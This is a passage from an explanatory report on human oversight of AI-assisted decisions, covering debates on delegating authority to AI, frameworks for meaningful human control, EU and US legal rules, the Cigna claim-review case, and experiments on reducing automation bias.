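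However, Naito argues that where errors are very harmful, we should look at the number of serious failures, which can rise even when the error rate falls. An office that makes 1,000 decisions with a 5% error rate makes 50 mistakes, while one that uses AI to make 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate makes 100. This is a useful warning, but we should also count the good that the extra 9,000 decisions do. If they are loans to people who would otherwise have had none, the benefit may outweigh the 50 extra mistakes.

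### The dispute of November 2026

If AI becomes a better judge than people in most fields, the argument from accuracy seems to favour handing it more and more decisions. AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers.

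Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

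Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI that governs society, which he opposes, and AI that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks would often be desirable and save many lives, though he would slow or stop some uses. He also wanted meaningful human supervision of AI that helps build its successors, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

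Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks mostly fit his distinction, since a system that treats a patient is completing a task. All the companies involved sell AI that does more and more work by itself, so what their products allow is better evidence of their views than their executives' statements.

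The distinction is sound because an AI's accuracy can justify letting it do a task without giving it the right to govern. Citizens are entitled to choose their tax policy even if an AI would choose a better one. But the boundary between tasks and government is hard to draw. Matching a donated kidney to a patient by agreed rules is a task, while deciding whether younger patients should come first is a question of government. An AI that settles thousands of unclear benefit claims may gradually make policy, even if each ruling looks like a task.

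To govern themselves, people need to set the rules, see how an AI system applies them, and be able to change or withdraw the system. Enough people must understand the system to do this, but a person doesn't have to approve each ruling.

### Which arguments need a person on every output?

| Argument | What a person has to do | On every output? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Make a reliable check | Only where errors are harmful or common enough to justify it |
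| Accountability | Answer for the results, with the power to change them | No, unless the person presents the work as their own |
| A hearing | Listen to people who object | Only where an appeal would come too late |
| Moral judgement | Decide the case | Yes |
| Resilience | Do some of the work without AI | No |
| Self-government | Set the rules and be able to withdraw the system | No |

Nevada could apply this by having referees decide a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's draft, to keep them in practice and measure the AI's errors. They would also hear appeals and decide claims that depend on a moral question, such as whether someone had good reason to quit. A named official would be accountable for the rest. The referees would sign far fewer rulings than under the state's plan, but they would have time to read the evidence for each one.

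## When is human supervision meaningful, and what does the law require?

Supervision is meaningful when the supervisor has the ability to spot errors, the power to change the result, enough time, and a motive to do the job well. Power is the easiest of these to provide because an employer can write it into a job description. Most of the legal and professional rules below require that supervisors have this power and some expertise. They do much less to ensure that supervisors have enough time, and none expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch.

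### Four conditions for a supervisor

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor can reliably prevent a harm, and so be effective, only if four conditions hold: some available action would prevent the harm, and the supervisor knows this, is able to carry the action out, and wants to.

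| Condition | What the supervisor needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work, or the company ignores objections |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risks and the remedies | The supervisor sees the AI's summary but not the documents behind it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and follow through, which includes staying attentive | Watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
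| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk, balanced against other legitimate interests | A racist reviewer of university applications overrides high rankings for applicants of colour |

According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. This makes Elish's worry about operators who take the blame more precise, because it implies that blaming a supervisor is unfair if they lacked the power, the knowledge or the self-control to prevent the harm. A supervisor who fails only the fourth condition, such as an official who could easily have read the file but didn't bother, is responsible for the mistake but was no use in preventing it.

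Supervisors can have the wrong intentions without any malice. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring supervisors to explain their decisions may make them more careful, but if they have to file a report only when they override the AI, they have a reason not to override it. Nevada's plan for unemployment rulings had this flaw. An office could avoid it by asking for a short reason with every decision.

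The main weakness of the four conditions is that they require a supervisor to have "sufficient" power and knowledge without specifying how much that is. The researchers left this open deliberately, because a factory robot needs different controls from an admissions tool, but it allows any hospital to declare that its doctors know enough. The trained doctors in the Pakistani trial seemed to meet all four conditions, yet they followed many of the planted errors. We could say they lacked epistemic access in those cases, but we know this only because the trial's researchers planted the errors and counted how many the doctors followed.

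### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a different account, which covers the whole system, including the people who design it and decide where to use it. The paper discusses weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments and scholars agreed that such weapons needed "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant. Having a person in the loop was clearly not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may know nothing that would justify doing anything else.

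Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. This depends on what the system would do if the facts were different, as well as on what it has done so far. Their example is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

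A good record can hide the same problem in an office. Suppose an AI drafts a refusal for every benefit claimant who quit a job, and in the first month nobody had a good reason for quitting. All its refusals that month are correct, but it would also refuse someone who quit because their employer had stopped paying them, and no review of the first month's letters would reveal this. A better test is to change the one fact that ought to matter in an old case and see whether the draft changes.

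The definition requires human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be those of the operator, the designer or the legislators who wrote the rules. A system under meaningful control can therefore still cause wrongful harm. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful control and the commander is guilty.

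People also have several reasons at once. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the theory to AI agents, uses Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between immediate reasons, such as wanting to send this draft, and longer-term ones. An agent can follow the immediate reasons but fail to follow the longer-term ones. For example, someone looking for work asks an agent to clear their inbox, and it archives everything unread, including an interview invitation. A person who approved each step might see nothing wrong, because every step does what they asked.

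The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a manager who buys a system and gives staff ten seconds per case may be responsible for an error that nobody on duty could have caught.

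Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. As a result, no single person has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Something similar could easily happen when a software company knows that its model misreads handwritten dates but the hospital manager who signs for the system does not.

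Neither condition requires a person to approve every output. A designer can also improve control by changing a system's surroundings. For example, self-driving cars that handle cyclists badly could have their own lanes. Similarly, an office could let AI draft appointment reminders and leave refusals to its staff.

The theory is harder to apply than Sterz and colleagues' four conditions because people can disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on AI development, describes tracking and tracing as high-level requirements and says developers did not yet have a description of the properties that would satisfy them in practice.

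### Supervision in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework from a research seminar in Germany. Its most useful addition is the idea that supervision needs several layers, because different people can see different errors. This applies, for example, to an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

- **Real-time layer:** A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient.
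- **Systemic layer:** A system designer looks at results over many scans, notices that the tool is getting worse, and has it retrained.
- **Compliance layer:** A compliance officer uses patients' reports to enforce the hospital's legal and contractual duties, and can order the same retraining.

A radiologist who sees one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a slow decline in an AI tool's performance, and clinicians who used the Epic Sepsis Model had the same difficulty. A designer who monitors monthly averages is better placed to notice the decline but will not catch an individual error in time to help the patient, so neither can replace the other.

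The framework also breaks noticing an error into steps. The information has to be available, and the supervisor has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Suppose an AI-drafted letter gives the wrong date for a claim. The reviewer may not have the file, may miss the correct date on page nine, or may see it and assume it belongs to another claim. The first failure calls for access, the second for a better screen, and the third for training. Telling the reviewer to be careful would fix none of them. Once the reviewer notices the error, they must also be able to act on it, and an effective action must still be feasible.

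Gaube and colleagues define effective supervision by its results: it makes harm less likely and less severe. This avoids the trouble with "sufficient", though it requires an organisation to collect evidence. They also provide a template for describing who supervises what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template showed that two people were formally in charge of supervision, so each could leave it to the other. The template seems useful for finding gaps on paper, but the researchers have not tested whether organisations that fill it in catch more errors.

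### Questions to ask of a real arrangement

A manager, an inspector or a worried employee can turn these theories into six questions.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| How many minutes does the reviewer have for each case? | Less time than it takes to read the evidence |
| What can the reviewer see besides the AI's output? | Only a summary by the same AI |
| Could the reviewer do the task without the AI? | They never learned, or last did it years ago |
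| Can the reviewer refuse, and what happens then? | Refusing takes a report or a manager's consent, and approving takes a click |
| Does working slowly cost the reviewer anything? | Targets for speed and none for accuracy |
| What share of the AI's errors does the reviewer catch? | Nobody knows |

Supervision can still be meaningful when the answer to one question is bad. For example, a paralegal can check whether a cited case exists without being able to write the brief. But time and independent evidence are hard to do without, because a reviewer who lacks either one can judge only whether the output looks right.

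The last question matters most because it can reveal a failure that the other five would not. An office can answer it by adding letters with known mistakes to the reviewer's pile and stopping them before they go out. It would need a fair number of these letters to get a precise estimate. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%. The office should also count how often the reviewer wrongly changes letters that were already correct.

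### Two hundred letters a day

A reviewer at a benefits office who has to approve 200 AI-drafted letters in an eight-hour day has 2 minutes 24 seconds for each one, even with no lunch or meetings. Reading a 300-word letter at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, which leaves 69 seconds to open the claimant's file, find the relevant facts, compare them with the letter and fix any mistakes.

Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and catches 70% of errors, while a skim catches 20%. If 5% of the letters contain an error, that makes 10 faulty letters a day.

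| Arrangement | Letters a person reads | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer skims everything | 200 | 2 |
| One reviewer properly checks 80 letters, chosen at random | 80 | 2.8 |
| One reviewer properly checks the 80 riskiest letters, which contain 8 of the 10 errors | 80 | 5.6 |
| Two and a half reviewers properly check everything | 200 | 7 |

With these invented numbers, having a person sign every letter at no extra cost is the worst of the four arrangements. Checking the riskiest 80 letters catches nearly three times as many errors, although 120 letters go out unread. If the office misjudges which letters are risky, most of the errors could end up in the unread pile, so the reviewer should also read a few random letters from it.

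Heavy workloads are a concern for governments too. For *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, Lamchek and Trieu (2026) interviewed 14 people involved in the Australian government's trials of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. The agencies relied mainly on users to check what Copilot wrote. Most interviewees thought the risk of false information was low and manageable, because they used Copilot for things they could easily verify, such as summaries of meetings they had attended. But some admitted that people under pressure might skip the check. One suggested that officials answering hundreds of emails a day from the public might let Copilot reply without reading its answers.

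Lamchek and Trieu report that this would count as misuse of Copilot. That seems unfair if the workload makes proper use impossible. An official who has to answer 300 emails in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and the person who set that workload is more to blame than the official.

### Approval in 1.2 seconds

In one documented case, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed off on claim rejections too quickly to have read the claims. Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

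The system relied on a list, over a decade old, of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. It did not involve generative AI. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

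One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and the test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would probably have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found it justified.

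Cigna's doctors were qualified to judge such claims and, at least formally, had the authority to decide them. But they had no time, and former employees said they saw no patient records. They lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and Cigna gave them a motive not to seek it by sending them monthly scorecards of how many claims they had cleared. When a doctor signs a decision without reading anything, the signature only makes it look like a medical decision.

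Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. It also denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, and a careful doctor would probably also have refused some of the 300,000 claims.

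The case also shows that appeals, which the previous section favoured over advance approval for many decisions, do little to discipline an organisation that saves money whenever someone gives up. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Most of the bills were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said the company knew many patients would pay rather than argue.

### The EU AI Act

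The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed of the laws covered here on how people should supervise AI. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the wording that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the provider must enable supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

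- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in it. A hospital whose system has a good stop button still fails this duty if the person supervising it has had no training.

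Together, the two articles cover power and knowledge fairly well. Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, apart from large fines, which fall more on organisations than on reviewers. They also note that Article 14 requires an understanding of the system's output but does not mention its input. The reviewer of the 200 letters, for example, needs the claimant's file at least as much as an explanation of the draft.

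Article 14's item on automation bias is well meant but weak, because people who know about the bias can still fall for it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. It also addresses only one problem among many, and the list omits fatigue and boredom, which can ruin supervision just as thoroughly.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered. For AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the delay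 gives the EU's standards committee time to finish technical standards. A company that follows these standards once they are published will be presumed to comply with the Act.

These standards could fill some of the gaps, for example by requiring tests of whether supervisors catch errors. But Sterz and colleagues warn that the committee has to write standards for "effective" supervision without a legal definition of it, so courts may later reject them.

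Providers and deployers of a much wider range of systems already have a duty to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, which means helping them understand the systems they use. This duty would cover an office that gives its employees a chatbot, but the rules on supervision generally would not, because using a chatbot to draft a report or a legal brief doesn't by itself make it a high-risk system. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that even within the listed sectors, not every AI system is high-risk. Much of the over-reliance described in earlier sections therefore falls outside Article 14.

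### The GDPR and the token human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

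Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company could pay someone to click "approve" on every decision and claim that the article no longer applies. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If a European insurer had doctors sign 50 refusals in 10 seconds without opening a file, a regulator following these guidelines should treat the refusals as automated.

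In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender didn't have one for the score and SCHUFA, which did, would not have counted as making a decision.

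Under the ruling, the test is how much the score determines the outcome, even when a person has the formal power to decide. This is a better test than whether a human was present, but it is hard to apply. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't prove that a bank's loan officers are copying it, so a court would need other evidence, such as how long they spend on each file or whether they catch deliberately wrong scores.

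### Lawyers and doctors

Professional rules hold professionals responsible for their work and largely let them decide how to check it. Unlike the AI Act, these rules set no requirements for how a system is designed.

For American lawyers, the main guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024. Lawyers who use generative AI need a reasonable understanding of what it can and can't do, and they must verify its output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. Law firm managers should set policies and make sure staff are trained. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing an AI draft, but not for the hours that AI saved. Lawyers therefore don't lose income by checking slowly, at least where the client accepts the bill. The opinion is not binding, but the states' own rules for lawyers mostly follow the association's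 model rules.

Court rules are binding, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its law and facts. Although the rule is much older than ChatGPT, the judge in the Mata case used it to fine the lawyers. Some judges have added requirements for AI, which still vary from court to court. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024.

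Starr's order was unusually specific because it named a source of evidence other than the AI. The lawyers in Mata had asked ChatGPT whether the cases it gave them were real, and the order would have ruled out that kind of check. It would have done less about invented testimony like that in the New Mexico murder appeal, since legal databases don't contain the testimony from a trial. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it may also sign a certificate without reading it.

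The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, issued guidance in 2024 that holds doctors responsible for how they use AI. Under the guidance, doctors should be able to give reasons for following an AI recommendation as well as for rejecting one. This is fairer than requiring reasons only from doctors who reject it. But the doctor is still responsible for the result, even though a hospital often chooses the software and sets the length of appointments.

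| Rule | Power | Knowledge | Time | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Secured | Mostly secured, though not access to the input | "Support" required, but no minimum | Fines on organisations |
| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | Secured, if the human is to count | Competence and all relevant data | Left to chance | Fines on organisations |
| American lawyers' duties | Comes with the job | Competence required | Left to the lawyer, who may bill for it | Fines and professional discipline |
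| American medical boards' guidance | Comes with the job | Left largely to the doctor | Left to the employer | Professional discipline |

The professional rules give individuals the strongest motive to check carefully, which helps when they control their own work, as many lawyers do. It helps much less when an employer sets the pace, because the threat of punishment doesn't give a reviewer more than the 69 seconds allotted to each letter. The European rules put more of the burden on the organisation, but it could satisfy most of their wording by appointing a trained, authorised reviewer and giving them far too much work.

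Regulators could use existing records to check whether employers push people to approve quickly, because employers that do so often track how quickly people approve. Cigna, for example, sent out a monthly spreadsheet showing how many claims each doctor had cleared.

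## Which measures make people check better?

Asking people to write down a reason for each decision has the clearest evidence behind it. In one trial, this cut acceptance of wrong suggestions by more than a third without reducing acceptance of right ones. Flagging doubtful answers also looks promising. General warnings seem to do little, and nobody appears to have tested some of the most sensible workplace measures on chatbot users.

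A good measure gets people to reject more wrong output without also rejecting more right output. Making people more suspicious is not enough. Someone who used to accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and now accepts 70% and 40%, catches more errors but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Warnings and training

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases, each with signs of two diseases, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the disease they had not chosen. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not see it.

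This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The interval is so wide that the warning could have roughly halved or doubled the rate. The students also rarely took the advice, so a warning had little to reduce. Because both diagnoses were defensible, switching was not necessarily a mistake.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which all the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Those who only had to click "accept" or "reject" still accepted 65% of the suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made flawed. The experiment had no group without the note, so the note may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't stop these students from accepting most of the flawed suggestions.

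Training is also not enough by itself. The doctors in the first Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still followed many planted errors. A course may be necessary, though, for people who don't know that chatbots invent references.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations of an AI's advice can make people accept more of it, whether it is right or wrong, even though seeing the AI's reasons should help people spot bad ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026) recounts this 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues.

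In five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023, cited in *AI Watchdog*, 2026) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task. Passi and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, the user has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

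A quotation with a page number is easier to check than a chatbot's usual explanation, which confidently argues that the answer must be right. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on a chatbot, while sources helped people reject more of its wrong answers. But sources help only if people open them. In the study by Ding and colleagues, even random citations made people trust an answer more.

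Passi and colleagues describe several other ways to make checking easier:

- **Background facts:** Giving people relevant facts from outside the model reduced their agreement with wrong answers from 61% to 47%.
- **Arguments on both sides:** Seeing the case for and against a claim improved accuracy by about 20% where a one-sided explanation was wrong.
- **Highlighted words:** Marking the words a model was least sure of more than doubled accuracy in one study of people researching cars. It did not help programmers, who did benefit when the marks showed which code would probably need editing.

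All of these can backfire, because people may find an explanation convincing even when it contains contradictions or inventions.

The largest recent test with doctors seems more favourable to explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer with little or no explanation.

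However, the step-by-step advice was also right more often, in 16 of the 20 cases compared with 15 for the short answer. That one extra case would raise the accuracy of a radiologist who always followed the advice by 5 percentage points, so better advice could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to show radiologists the same diagnoses with and without the reasoning.

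### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. If they reach their own conclusion before seeing the answer, they will notice any disagreement and may wonder which is right, whereas seeing the answer first lets them simply agree with it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and the rest had no AI.

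| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With forcing, people followed the AI's wrong advice 48% of the time, compared with 64% without forcing. They were still much less accurate on those questions than people who had no AI. They also seem to have done slightly worse when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing therefore makes most sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring right advice.

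Users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They found the forcing designs more complex, probably because they had to take extra steps to get advice that was usually right. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the people who most need them may benefit least.

Later results are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. Before giving their verdict, some answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

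People given questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people given questions about changed steps. But neither group differed detectably from people given no questions, and one adjusted analysis linked the questions about assumptions to less accurate feedback. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, although the people who got them accepted the most faulty drafts. A company that chooses a design by asking staff which one they like could easily pick the wrong one.

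When people see the AI's advice may matter too. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred strongly to a model's explanation when they saw it first, but Everett and colleagues found no clear difference between consulting AI first and consulting it second.

### Writing down a reason

Tao and colleagues got a clearer result by asking students for reasons. The students wrote a short data analysis proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four recommended an invented or misused theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a faulty inference and an unsuitable structure. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and half also had to justify each choice in writing.

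| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Gap | 16 points | 45 points |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a loss, which a good measure should avoid.

The reasons students wrote were often poor. One student accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some students rejected all the flawed suggestions with the words "Not really necessary". These decisions were right, but the reason doesn't show that the students had found the flaws. The researchers can't tell whether writing made students think harder or just slowed them down.

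Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. Half the suggestions were flawed, so each student who wrote reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion and spent about three more minutes. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed and the effect stayed the same, preventing one mistake would take about 83 suggestions and half an hour of extra work. The extra time is worth spending on a prescription or a court brief, but not on an internal email.

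### Traffic lights for doubtful answers

If errors are rare, it makes sense to direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), the second trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested this on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors.

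Half the doctors also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour, according to the trial's registration:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
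- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if it was 100%.

The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the first trial, though the two trials used different models and doctors.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference where the advice was right, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was wrong. But a red light on good advice could also have led doctors to reject it, and that loss would not be visible in the average. The average also doesn't show which of the two cues helped.

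A traffic light encourages people to check the recommendations it marks red more and the others less, so it can do harm if it misses too many errors. Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor catches 40 of those errors without the light. With it, the doctor catches 70% of the errors marked red but only 10% of the other errors.

| Errors marked red | Caught among red | Caught among the rest | Total caught |
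|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 56 | 2 | 58 |
| 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 28 |

With these invented numbers, the signal has to mark more than half the errors to be better than no signal. The danger appeared in the breast-screening study described earlier, where readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them.

False alarms can also do harm. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* describes an experiment with 2,159 people in which ChatGPT's fact checks could make people trust accurate news headlines less.

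The signal in the doctors' trial probably worked better than it would in a clinic. The researchers had inserted the errors, whereas in ordinary use GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes. The other two models would probably make some of the same mistakes, because AI models tend to fail on the same questions. Averaging the ratings can also hide a warning. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models' ratings are 100%, 100% and 75%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange, even though one rating is well below 90%. A light that turned red whenever any model gave a low rating would catch more errors but produce more false alarms.

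The strict rule for green is a sensible precaution, because few recommendations will get a colour that tells doctors to relax.

### What an organisation can do

The measures so far change what a person sees or does at the screen. An organisation also decides how much work people have, what it praises them for and whether they can safely object. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (Government Communications, 2025), which grew out of building a chatbot for the British government, argues that disclaimers and approval steps are not enough unless the organisation also gets these right.

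The toolkit imagines a manager, Sarah, who uses AI to score job applications. She must check the scores, but her training was optional. She changes none of them because each comes with a plausible reason and she assumes her employer would not have provided an unreliable tool. By introducing a system, an organisation gives staff a reason to trust it, and a warning in small print is unlikely to undo that. Sarah's story is a thought experiment rather than evidence, but the toolkit suggests practical changes, such as requiring training before staff can use the system and having a second person check the scores.

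A compulsory approval step does not guarantee that people check the output. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a system that drafts literature reviews and requires approval at three points. Afterwards, 35% said they highly trusted its summaries without further human checking. The survey measured attitudes after 15 minutes of use, not how many people would approve a review without reading it.

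**Accountability for accuracy.** In a 2000 follow-up to their flight simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Cigna's monthly scorecards, by contrast, held its doctors to account for the number of claims they cleared, which rewarded not checking. Naming the person responsible for each document is a reasonable step, but it will probably help only if that person has time to check and expects someone to review their accuracy.

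Airport security software occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. This measures vigilance and also gives screeners something to find. An office could similarly plant errors in AI drafts and tell reviewers whether they caught them.

Planted errors would also strengthen the incentive to check. The insurance clerk in the earlier example stopped reading letters when 1% contained an error, because a check cost 5 and was worth only 1.2 to the clerk. If the company plants errors in another 4% of letters, and missing one gets the clerk into as much trouble as missing a real one, a check is worth 6, so the clerk has a reason to keep reading. This works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, because the clerk will learn to skim for errors that are too obvious.

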